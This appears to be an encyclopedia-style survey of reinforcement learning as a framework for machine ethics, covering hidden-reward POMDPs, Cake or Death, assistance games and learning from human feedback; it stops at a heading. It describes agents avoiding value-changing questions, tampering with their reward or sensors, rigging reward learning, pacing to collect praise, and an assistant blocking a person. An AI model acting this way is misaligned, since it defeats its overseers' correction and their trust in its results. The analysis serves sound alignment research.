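# Reinforcement learning as a framework for machine ethics, 2015 to 2020

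## The problem these proposals addressed and the terms they use

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems, such as robots and software agents, can behave ethically towards people and one another. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, link the interest in combining the two to the success of reinforcement learning at computer games, since a method that trains an agent to make decisions is an obvious candidate for training it to make ethical ones. They single out a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong among the early work. Over the next five years, several research groups proposed designs for such an agent.

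### Rules written in advance

Most earlier machine ethics relied on explicit rules. A designer wrote down duties and prohibitions, often in a formal logic, and the system checked its options against them. Kaas's *Raising Ethical Machines* calls this the top-down approach and contrasts it with bottom-up methods such as reinforcement learning. *Reading the ethicists*, a forum post about journal articles on AI, reports that the systems in Vivek Nallur's 2020 survey of implemented machine ethics mostly used rule-following or constraint satisfaction, while a few used hand-written utility functions.

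In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), three computer scientists at Brown University, explain what they think is wrong with relying on rules and discuss several earlier systems before proposing their own. The paper appears in AAAI's workshop collection *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Other researchers in the collection also looked for alternatives to rules, with papers on teaching human values through stories and on defining human values for agents that learn them.

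Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had designed a robot that could turn down an instruction. Before obeying, it ran through a set of conditions, such as whether it knew how to do the task and whether doing it would violate a norm. One of its inference rules reads:

(obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ)) → goal(α, φ)

Under this formula, agent α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Abel and colleagues object that such a robot cannot reason about any condition or rule that its designers left out, so its principles may fail in a situation nobody foresaw. It also cannot learn new ethical rules. When it is unsure which rules are right, it cannot decide sensibly, because a formula of this kind cannot express that an action is probably wrong.

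They make the same complaint about Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, who used a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) that covers several agents. Bringsjord and his co-authors had themselves noted a further difficulty, that the people around a robot may not do what it works out they ought to do. Abel and colleagues write that their own approach will not have this limitation. This seems inconsistent with the end of their paper, which lists conflicts with agents who do not act ethically among the open problems.

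MedEthEx, a system for medical decisions, comes closer to what they wanted. It starts from prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them, and learns from decided cases which duties outrank others. But a person still has to supply the duties, and each case has to be entered as a well-formed dilemma. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the usual definition of a dilemma as a situation in which every available choice infringes some accepted ethical principle, but someone still has to decide. Marcello Guarini used no written duties and instead trained a neural network on cases that people had labeled permissible or impermissible. The network's verdicts were hard to explain, and if one actor appeared more often than another in the training cases, the network could learn different rules for the two. Both objections also apply to a reward function that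 an agent learns and stores in a neural network, as in several of the later proposals.

Neither MedEthEx nor Guarini's network belongs to a system that makes a series of decisions and learns from them. Reinforcement learning addresses that complaint most directly. It does less to address the complaint about writing things in advance, because somebody must still write the reward, or at least decide what the agent may learn it from. Researchers also continued to use rules after they took up reinforcement learning. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) still lists rule-based approaches as one of two recurring limitations of machine ethics within reinforcement learning.

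### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It describes repeated choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and what the agent does in it. The example used here is a robot that delivers parcels.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether it still has the parcel. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left. Transition probabilities, written T(s, a, s′), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, and the task reward is the part for the job the agent was built to do. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so γ = 1 means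 no discounting.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the sum of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E( R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ), with s₀ = s

The Q-value does the same for an action in a state. It is the expected sum if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

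Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), summed over all next states s′

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. An agent with the optimal Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state. Many learning algorithms estimate these values from experience, using a table for small problems and a neural network for large ones.

An MDP assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the true state is hidden. The agent receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief, b(s), which is the probability it assigns to each possible state. The value of a policy is then its average value over the possible states, weighted by the belief, Σ b(s) V^π(s). Abel and colleagues stress that an optimal policy for a POMDP takes account of the information an action provides as well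 as its reward, so it may give up some reward to gain information. Finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is computationally intractable even over a limited number of steps, and no algorithm can do it in general over an unlimited number.

Three more terms concern where rewards come from. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, usually a person's, for an agent to learn from. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the agent starts from behavior and infers the reward function that would explain it, which reverses the ordinary problem. Reward shaping means adding a reward to the original one to guide learning. Engineers commonly use it to speed up learning and hope not to change the best policy, whereas someone who adds a reward for ethical reasons usually wants the best policy to change.

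### What a missing reward term does

Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for every step. It can take a short route of 4 steps that harms someone or a safe route of 8 steps that harms nobody. The designer thought about speed and left harm out of the reward.

| | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 8 |
| Harm to a person | yes | no |
| Return, no discounting | 20 − 4 = 16 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
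| Return with a penalty of 5 for the harm | 11 | 12 |
| Return with γ = 0.9 and no penalty | 11.1 | 3.9 |

Without discounting, the Q-value of setting off on the short route is 16 and that of the safe route is 12, so the robot takes the short route. The learning worked correctly, and more training would only make the robot do harm more consistently. The robot would choose the safe route if the reward function subtracted more than 4 for the harm, the difference between the two returns.

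The number 4 has no moral content. It reflects the four extra steps on the safe route, and it changes with the circumstances. If roadworks lengthen the safe route to 10 steps, its return drops to 10, and a robot with a penalty of 5 goes back to the short route, which returns 11. If the short route harms someone only one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 40 to change the robot's choice. Discounting also changes the threshold. With γ = 0.9 and the delivery reward arriving on the last step, the gap between the routes is about 7.3. If the harm happens on the fourth step of the short route, the penalty must be almost 10, because the robot discounts the harm too. A robot with a penalty of 5 will therefore do harm whenever doing so saves enough steps.

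Designers routinely add penalties of this sort. AIhub's *designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) gives the examples of a robot that uses extremely large torques and one that carries a glass of water over sensitive equipment. The difficulty it raises is where penalties are needed rather than how large they should be, because designers cannot easily anticipate where along its path an agent will meet the crucial action. The old complaint about rules therefore applies to penalties too, since a robot receives no penalty for a harm that nobody listed.

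Watching people only partly helps. Suppose the robot applies IRL to observations of a person who carries parcels by the safe route. If that person also assigns a penalty of 1 to each step, the robot can infer that they assign a penalty of at least 4 to the harm. It cannot tell whether that penalty is 5 or 500, and the two values would lead to very different behavior if the safe route were closed.

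### Four places where ethics can enter

The proposals of these years differ mainly in which part of the agent they change. In order of date:

- 2016, a hidden reward. Abel and colleagues, taking up a problem that Armstrong had posed, treat the correct ethical reward as something the agent does not know and can ask about. The delivery robot might give even odds to the harm costing 0 or 10. The short route is then worth 11 on average and the safe route 12, while asking first and choosing accordingly is worth 14, less the cost of the question.
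- 2018, an added reward. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin proposed ethics shaping, which adds to the task reward an ethical reward derived from ordinary human behavior. If most people go the long way round, the robot loses reward for doing otherwise.
- 2019, a choice between policies. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained one policy on the task reward and another on demonstrations of acceptable behavior, with a further learned component, the orchestrator, to decide at each step which of the two acts. The robot would drive by the first policy on an empty road and switch to the second where the routes divide.
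- 2020, several rewards at once. Researchers who took the idea of moral uncertainty from philosophy gave the agent a separate moral reward for each ethical theory that might be correct. The agent then needs some procedure for acting when the theories disagree about the short route.

These approaches overlap. If the agent adds its several rewards together with fixed weights, it again has a single reward with extra terms, and the delivery robot again treats harm as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. The second policy in an orchestrated agent also depends on a reward, which IRL infers from the demonstrations. Keeping rewards separate is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) report that some researchers consider it an ideal framework for developing AI that fits human values, but they add that the field has explored the ethical side very little.

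### What researchers went on to build

Vishwanath and colleagues systematically reviewed the wider literature. They searched seven databases for works that contained "reinforcement learning" and at least one of eight other phrases, including "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "value alignment". The search returned 605 hits. They kept journal articles, conference papers and book chapters published before 4 January 2024, then removed duplicates and works that did not use reinforcement learning for moral decision-making.

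The introduction gives 62 as the number of papers carefully analyzed, but the section on selection describes a more focused review that reduced those 62 to 48. The tables together cite about fifty different works, which fits 48 much better.

The search had gaps that matter for the years before 2020. The seven databases did not include AAAI's own publications, and the reference list omits the 2016 paper by Abel and colleagues. The search would also have missed any work on learning rewards from human judgments that did not use one of the eight phrases.

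Within the sample, the reward is where most of the ethics went. This is how often the review lists a paper under each component:

| Component modified | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 22 |
| Policy | 8 |
| Value function | 3 |
| Objective function of the learning algorithm | 2 |
| Other (such as the set of available actions) | 4 |

Four papers appear in two rows, so the table covers 35 works. A second table sorts papers by the type of reinforcement learning. Thirteen use several objectives and seven use IRL or a variant of it. Together these two approaches account for 19 of the 42 papers in that table, although Vishwanath and colleagues write that most researchers adopted one of them. Another 13 papers use quite standard methods. Only two use a POMDP, so few papers in this sample model an agent that is uncertain about its surroundings, let alone about ethics.

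The counts for ethical theory need more caution, because they reflect how researchers presented their rewards more than what their agents did. The review lists 11 different papers under consequentialism (one of them twice), 12 under deontology, four under virtue ethics and 13 under the values of human experts, and leaves five unspecified. Most of the papers never name a theory, however, so the reviewers had to assign one. If the researchers had encoded norms or rules, the paper counted as deontological, even though the agent still maximized a number. If they had not, it generally counted as consequentialist. By that standard, the delivery robot counts as deontological if its reward includes a rule against harm and consequentialist if its reward includes a penalty for harm, although the arithmetic could be identical.

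The experiments are even harder to compare, because very few teams shared a test setting. The only kind of example that caught on was the fair sharing of resources among several agents, in settings that ranged from abstract foraging games to the distribution of water among communities. Two papers used a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Four used a game about putting rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents, but all four came from the same team. Many others used a grid with forbidden squares, and the reviewers often found it difficult to see what made this an ethical example rather than a general exercise in safe or constrained learning. The same objection applies to the delivery robot, because replacing the injured person with wet cement would not change any of the numbers above.

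Because there were so few common tests, researchers generally compared their agent with one that was not designed to represent ethics. Such a baseline is easy to beat when the ordinary task reward favors the wrong act, and beating it does not show whether a different way of building in ethics would have done better on the same problem.

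## An ethical reward the agent does not know and can ask about

The hidden-reward design of Abel and colleagues responds to a problem that Armstrong described a year earlier in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). If programmers cannot write down the right values for an agent, they might let it learn them while it works, for example by asking people questions. But the agent already has some values when it decides what to ask, and it can often predict the answers. It may leave a question out, or put it to somebody who is tired or easily led, because one answer would suit its present values better than another. Armstrong called this motivated value selection.

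### How an agent can come to avoid an answer

Armstrong considered an agent with several candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible course of events. These play the part of ethical rewards. The agent treats one candidate as correct but does not know which, so it weights each by its probability of being correct and adds them up. It then takes the action a with the highest value of

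Σ P(w | e, a) · ( Σ u(w) · P(C(u) | w) )

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w and the inner one over candidate utilities u. Here e is the evidence so far, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility. Armstrong took no position on whether moral truths exist, and "correct" refers only to what the agent's program treats as its morality.

His example, Cake or Death, takes its name from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent gives even odds to two views of ethics, one in which baking cakes is good and one in which killing people is good. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is good, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is good. It can also ask which view is right before it acts, and it will fully believe the answer.

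Suppose a programmer makes a small slip and writes P(C(u) | e, a) in place of P(C(u) | w). The weights then reflect what the agent believes now, even in worlds where it will have learned more. The agent therefore judges its future acts by its present values and treats any change in those values as a loss. If it asks, the answer is equally likely to be "cake", in which case it bakes a cake, or "death", in which case it kills three people. It counts both outcomes at half weight, so the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. Killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

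With the correct formula, asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent asks. But Armstrong found a second version of the problem that the correct formula does not prevent. Suppose the agent has inferred from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake", but its weights stay even until it hears the answer. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 at the current weights, so the agent prefers not to ask. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have given up utility to get the answer.

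Ordinary beliefs about facts do not allow this. Somebody who knows that they will be certain of rain tomorrow should be certain of it today. Armstrong asked for the same consistency in values and called it "conservation of expected ethics":

E( P(C(u) | a) ) = P(C(u)), for every utility u and action a

An agent that meets this condition can change its probabilities by asking, but it cannot expect to push them in a chosen direction.

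He then showed that the condition is too weak. Let the agent be unsure which option is easy, so that it will be able to make three of one thing and one of the other. It will find out which before it acts, it will choose the easy option, and it expects 1.5. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. The situation is symmetrical between cake and death, so both probabilities stay at one half on average and the equation holds. But once the agent has this information it will make one of the hard thing, worth 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid the source. To close this gap, the equation must also hold conditionally on every fact h:

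E( P(C(u) | h, a) ) = P(C(u) | h)

Armstrong wrote that it was unclear how to design such an agent, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful. His own way out was an agent indifferent to having its values changed. When it receives a signal to switch from utility u to utility v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus a constant from the past. The subtracted term removes whatever the agent expects to gain under v. The added term gives it what it would have expected had it kept u. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch or by bringing it about. The price is that it has no motive to learn what is ethical, which Abel and colleagues regarded as the main disadvantage. Armstrong named another. Just before a switch, the agent will sacrifice anything it is about to value for a tiny gain in what it values now.

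### Making the ethical reward part of the hidden state

Abel and colleagues keep the agent's aim fixed and treat the correct ethical reward as something the agent has not yet observed. They make this reward part of the hidden state of a POMDP, so that each state includes both the ordinary situation and which ethical reward applies. A single reward function R(s, a) then covers every possible ethical reward. The agent can ask questions, and it uses the answers to update its belief about ethics as it would use any other observation.

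They point to two differences from Armstrong's agent. First, the objective never changes, only the agent's expectation of it, so the agent cannot make its task easier by avoiding information. Second, the hidden state produces the answer, so predicting the answer also means predicting what is ethical. In Armstrong's second version, the agent was sure it would hear "cake" but still gave even odds that killing was right. A POMDP agent cannot hold both beliefs if its companion answers truthfully, because certainty that the answer will be "cake" means b(cake) = 1. Killing is then worth 0, and the agent bakes without needing to ask.

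A short inequality shows why a free and truthful answer never hurts:

Σ b(s) · max R(s, a) ≥ max Σ b(s) · R(s, a)

Each maximum is over actions. On the left, the agent learns the state and then picks the best action for it. On the right, it must pick one action for all the states it thinks possible. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that knows the state could still take the action it would have chosen without knowing it. Decision theorists call the difference between the two sides the value of information, which is the most reward the agent should give up to get the answer.

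This approach depends on the observation function, which gives the probability of each answer in each hidden state. The designer has to supply this function, the list of candidate rewards and the initial belief. In both of their examples, Abel and colleagues assumed that one answer reveals the correct reward. They expected inverse reinforcement learning, feedback from people and work on natural language to replace the abstract "ask" action in practice.

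### Cake or Death with a price on the question

As a POMDP, Cake or Death has one hidden state in which baking is ethical, another in which killing is, and an end state. The reward is 1 for baking in the first state, 3 for killing in the second and 0 for everything else. The agent initially considers the first two states equally likely.

| Policy | Baking is ethical | Killing is ethical | Value at even odds |
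|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best policy is to ask, which Abel and colleagues call sensible. The second-best policy is to kill three people on a 50 percent chance that killing is ethical, and its expected reward is only 0.5 lower.

That margin is the value of the information, so the agent behaves well only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.5. With a penalty of 0.6, asking is worth 1.4 and the agent kills without asking. Delay also makes asking less valuable. Asking takes one step, so with a discount factor γ the policy is worth 2γ, and the agent stops asking when γ is below 0.75. Asking is also worth less if the companion is fallible, falling to 1.6 if the companion is right 80% of the time. At 70%, after an answer of "cake", killing is still worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and baking only 0.7,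 so the agent would kill whatever the companion said and gains nothing by asking.

This happens because the table gives killing three people when killing is wrong a reward of 0, the same as doing nothing. If the reward were −10 instead, killing at once would be worth 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, and the best act without asking would be baking, worth 0.5. The agent would ask if asking reduced its reward by no more than 1.5, and would otherwise bake a cake. But the designer has to put in the −10, because uncertainty about ethics makes an agent cautious only to the extent that the candidate rewards penalize mistakes.

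Abel and colleagues note that their agent will not gather information when doing so carries a very large penalty, which they regard as especially important for ethics. For example, it will not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. This safeguard works only if the agent already expects the experiments to be bad. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to their being very wrong, with a penalty of 100, and a 99% chance to their being harmless. The expected penalty is 1, so if the results would be worth 2 to it, it performs the experiments. The agent does not know whether the experiments are wrong, so its initial belief largely determines whether it avoids them.

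The claim also assumes that the dangerous action is the one that gathers information. In Cake or Death, the agent gathers information by asking a harmless question, and it kills without asking if the question would reduce its reward too much.

### Burning Room

In their second example, which they devised themselves, a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route goes through the fire, if there is one, and may destroy the robot. The long route avoids the fire, but the object may burn in the meantime. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. It should take the risk for a pet but not for a can of soda.

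The rewards are:

- 10 for bringing the object out safely by the short route, and 6 by the long route
- −10 if the fire destroys the object
- −20 if the fire destroys the robot and the person values the robot more, and −5 if the person values the object more
- −0.5 for asking which of the two the person values more

In a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7, and the long route loses the object with probability 0.05. Without a fire, the short route is worth 10 whatever the person prefers, so the robot takes it and has no reason to ask. (The formal model includes no observation that would reveal a fire. Presumably the robot can simply see one.)

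For a room on fire, Abel and colleagues give the long route a value of 5.7. They give the short route −11 if the person values the robot more and 6.5 if the person values the object more. They conclude that the robot should ask first, then take the long route in one case and the short route in the other. They do not average these values over the robot's belief, as they did in Cake or Death, and at even odds the conclusion does not follow. With no discounting, asking first is worth

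−0.5 + 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.6

and the long route is worth 5.7 without any question. The robot should go the long way round and leave the person in peace.

More generally, let p be the probability that the person values the robot more. Asking is worth 6 − 0.8p, and the short route is worth 6.5 − 17.5p. Asking beats the long route only if p is below 0.375 and beats the short route only if p is above about 0.03. The conclusion is right between those limits, but the paper gives no reason to think that p lies there.

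The two values for the short route are also inconsistent. The −11 comes from 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20), so the robot earns the 10 only when it survives, and otherwise the object presumably burns with it. The 6.5 comes from 10 − 0.7 × 5, so the object gets out even when the robot does not. The person's preferences cannot affect whether the object burns. The 5.7 for the long route is 0.95 × 6, which also leaves out the penalty of 10 for a burned object. Including that penalty would lower the value by 0.5.

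The table shows the effect of correcting these values in either direction. It adds up all the rewards that apply, as the figure of 6.5 requires, and assumes that the robot takes the better route after asking.

| Assumption about the short route | Long route | Short route, person values robot more | Short route, person values object more | Ask first, even odds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
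| As printed | 5.7 | −11 | 6.5 | 5.6 | Long route |
| Object always gets out | 5.2 | −4 | 6.5 | 5.35 | Ask |
| Object burns with the robot | 5.2 | −18 | −7.5 | 4.7 | Long route |

If the object always gets out, Abel and colleagues are right, and asking is best for any p between about 0.05 and 0.62. But the margin at even odds is only 0.15, and it disappears if γ falls below about 0.97. If the object burns with the robot, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so there is no reason to ask. This second reading seems at least as natural, since a robot that burns up inside the room cannot easily carry the object out.

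These slips do not undermine the general method, because a POMDP solver given one consistent set of numbers would find the right policy for them. But they show how much the decision to ask depends on details that have little to do with ethics. They also show how hard it is to predict what a robot will do by reading its reward function, even with three actions and one unknown preference.

### Whether such an agent would tamper with its reward

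In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reinforcement learning was a poor basis for an ethical agent, because a sufficiently intelligent agent that maximizes reward would modify its own reward signal as the easiest way to a high score. Abel and colleagues reply that this objection applies only to reinforcement learning in which the agent does not know the reward function and tries to maximize the reward events it observes. Researchers also commonly give the agent its reward function and leave it uncertain about how the world works. Such an agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function. If the delivery robot considers rewriting its software to register a thousand deliveries, it will give that plan no value because the plan delivers no parcels.

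The reply seems to fit their own proposal badly, because there the agent does not know the ethical reward, but it can be partly defended. In Cake or Death, the agent knows what each act earns in each hidden state, but not which state it is in. If it could make its companion say "death" regardless of the truth, the answer would be the same in both states and would leave the agent's belief at even odds. Killing would still be worth 1.5, compared with 2 for an honest answer, so the agent has no reason to forge answers as long as it knows they are forged.

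*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version of this argument, using causal diagrams that link the agent's decisions, the state of the world and the reward. If an observation can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. An answer in Abel and colleagues' model is an observation of this kind.

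But the same paper distinguishes two ways to tamper, and knowing the reward function helps with only one of them. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function has no reason to rewrite it, but may still have a reason to interfere with the information the function receives. If a robot computes its reward from a camera image, it can score well by putting a picture in front of the camera. A POMDP avoids this in theory, because its reward depends on the true state. The robot's builder then has to define the reward in terms of the world rather than sensor readings, which is much harder.

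The approach also assumes that a correct ethical reward exists independently of the answers the agent receives. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption. In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier career, so it is worth 10 if it becomes the child's goal, while medicine is worth 1. If both parents are bound to agree, the child learns something by asking either of them. The paper calls this learning uninfluenceable, because facts about the environment settle the reward. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the child can ask the mother and get 10. It has then learned nothing, because it chose its goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls this process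 riggable and shows that an agent in such a process may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering in order to end up with the easiest one.

A weaker condition, which they call unriggability, requires that no policy can shift the expected reward function. This closely resembles Armstrong's first equation from 2015 and has a similar gap. For example, suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which color it plays, and it is rewarded if that color wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a win by white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

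The hidden-state design is uninfluenceable by construction if the designer's observation function is accurate. Under an accurate function, the child would learn nothing about the right career by asking two parents whose opposite opinions are already known. A designer who instead programs a robot to treat any answer as final has built the riggable version, even though the two designs look identical when there is only one person to ask. Abel and colleagues leave open who that person should be, suggesting that the robot could either consult one person who takes responsibility for its actions or learn many people's preferences and maximize some combination of them. The second option lets the robot choose whom to consult.

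### Assistance games and the attempts to scale them

Cake or Death has only three policies worth considering, few enough to compare by hand, but larger problems have far too many. A plan for a POMDP must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive, so the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and three possible observations, as in Burning Room, a three-step plan contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 choices, which makes about 1.6 million possible plans. A fourth step raises the number to about 12 billion billion. Abel and colleagues list approximate solutions as the first of their open problems. They wanted methods like those that exist for MDPs, with a guaranteed bound on the error, so that an agent would never stray too far from the best ethical behavior.

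In the same year, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presented a closely related model. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. As in the hidden-utility POMDP, the robot starts with a belief about θ and improves it by observation. Abel and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, producing answers with fixed probabilities, whereas in the cooperative model the human is a second player who also chooses actions and may choose them to teach the robot.

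In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in all. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that paperclips are worth more and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they earn only 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains about 4 overall. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, so it doesn't account for this kind of signal.

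Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can convert any such game into a POMDP for a single decision-maker, and that the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the model to a robot that a person may want to shut down. It presents the robot's uncertainty about the reward as a source of incentives to accept correction. It also measures how much expected value falls when designers make the robot more uncertain than it needs to be.

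Converting the problem to a POMDP greatly increases the number of actions to consider, because the decision-maker has to choose a complete rule for the human, with one action for each possible θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a human and a robot who cook together. Each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, and only the human knows the recipe. With two recipes there are 4² × 4 = 64 combined actions at each step, and with ten there would be about 4 million. Malik and colleagues noticed that the human knows everything relevant, so an algorithm can compute the human's best reply to each robot plan directly instead of searching through all the rules. It then has to consider only the robot's four actions, however many recipes there are. Their method also works for people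 who choose imperfectly, as long as they are more likely to choose better actions and that relationship is known.

Even so, researchers could solve only games with fewer than 20 possible goals until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, a version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

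They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed. An assistant that does not know the plan usually gets blocks wrong at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself. In their own algorithm, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

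| Assistant, tested with a simulated person | Share of house completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 to the expert. They were impressed that the first assistant learned from corrections. When somebody removed one wrong block, the assistant removed similar ones.

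This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully on a belief over an enormous number of possible rewards, which had seemed infeasible in 2016. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because the hidden reward was a building plan, every mistake carried the same small penalty, and nobody could be harmed. The assistant also needed a model of how people behave, which was trained partly on 18 recorded sessions with five people. A poor model of the person would mislead the assistant in the same way as an inaccurate observation function.

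There are also theoretical limits. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play many rounds while the human's preferences change. They give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee holds only if the assistant's actions do not affect the human's preferences. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, whereas the agent in Cake or Death receives only the answer to its question.

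Assistants built on language models now also have to decide when to ask. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains them on a reward with explicit numerical penalties, so that they learn when a clarifying question is worth asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present an assistant that makes this decision without training. It generates several weighted guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. Exact POMDP planning is intractable here as well, so the assistant looks only a step or so ahead. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth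 as many questions. One language model played the users in these experiments, and another estimated the reward.

The reward in this system is structured like the one in Cake or Death. Reaching the user's goal earns a reward, and missing it earns less or nothing. Any harm from a wrong action has to be represented by a separate penalty, which the user can set. Unlike Abel and colleagues' examples, the system also accounts for corrections. If the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant often does better to act without asking. A later correction is impossible if the action ends the interaction, and it cannot undo the harm if a robot has killed three people.

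## Learning what people approve of from their feedback

Abel and colleagues name SABL, an algorithm that learns from a trainer's praise and criticism, as one method that could replace the abstract "ask" action. Abel's coauthors, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman, had helped to develop SABL and later developed another such algorithm, COACH.

Feedback is harder to interpret than an answer to a question. Suppose somebody says "good" as the delivery robot turns onto the safe route. They may be scoring the turn, telling the robot that the turn is right, or remarking that the robot is doing better than usual. If they say nothing, they may be content, displeased or not watching. Researchers built algorithms on each of these interpretations, and the same feedback can lead to different behavior under each.

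### Praise as a score to predict

Treating feedback as an ordinary reward, with 1 for every "good", is the most obvious approach, but it can teach a robot to collect praise instead of finishing its task. Suppose the trainer praises each step toward the customer's door and ignores each step away from it. A robot that maximizes its total reward will pace back and forth rather than deliver the parcel, because arriving ends the praise. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues ran into such loops in *Policy Shaping* (2013) when they added feedback to the reward in two simple video games. When the feedback was sparse or unreliable, their Pac-Man went back and forth between neighboring squares until a ghost came near.

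In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) designed an agent that looks only one step ahead. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much praise or criticism the trainer would give for action a in state s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, and it reduces reinforcement learning to the simpler problem of fitting a function to labeled examples. The robot in the example no longer paces, because a step toward the door always has a higher predicted score than a step away. But the trainer now has to anticipate the later consequences of each action. If a harmless-looking turn leads to an injury three streets later, the trainer has to criticize the turn.

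Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris. By its third game, an agent with a human trainer cleared more than 50 lines on average, and they report that it learned about ten times faster than the best agents without one. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they also recruited trainers from outside computer science, who needed about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of training. This shows that ordinary people can teach an agent quickly using only praise and criticism, at least when everyone agrees on what good play looks like.

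### Praise as evidence of the right action

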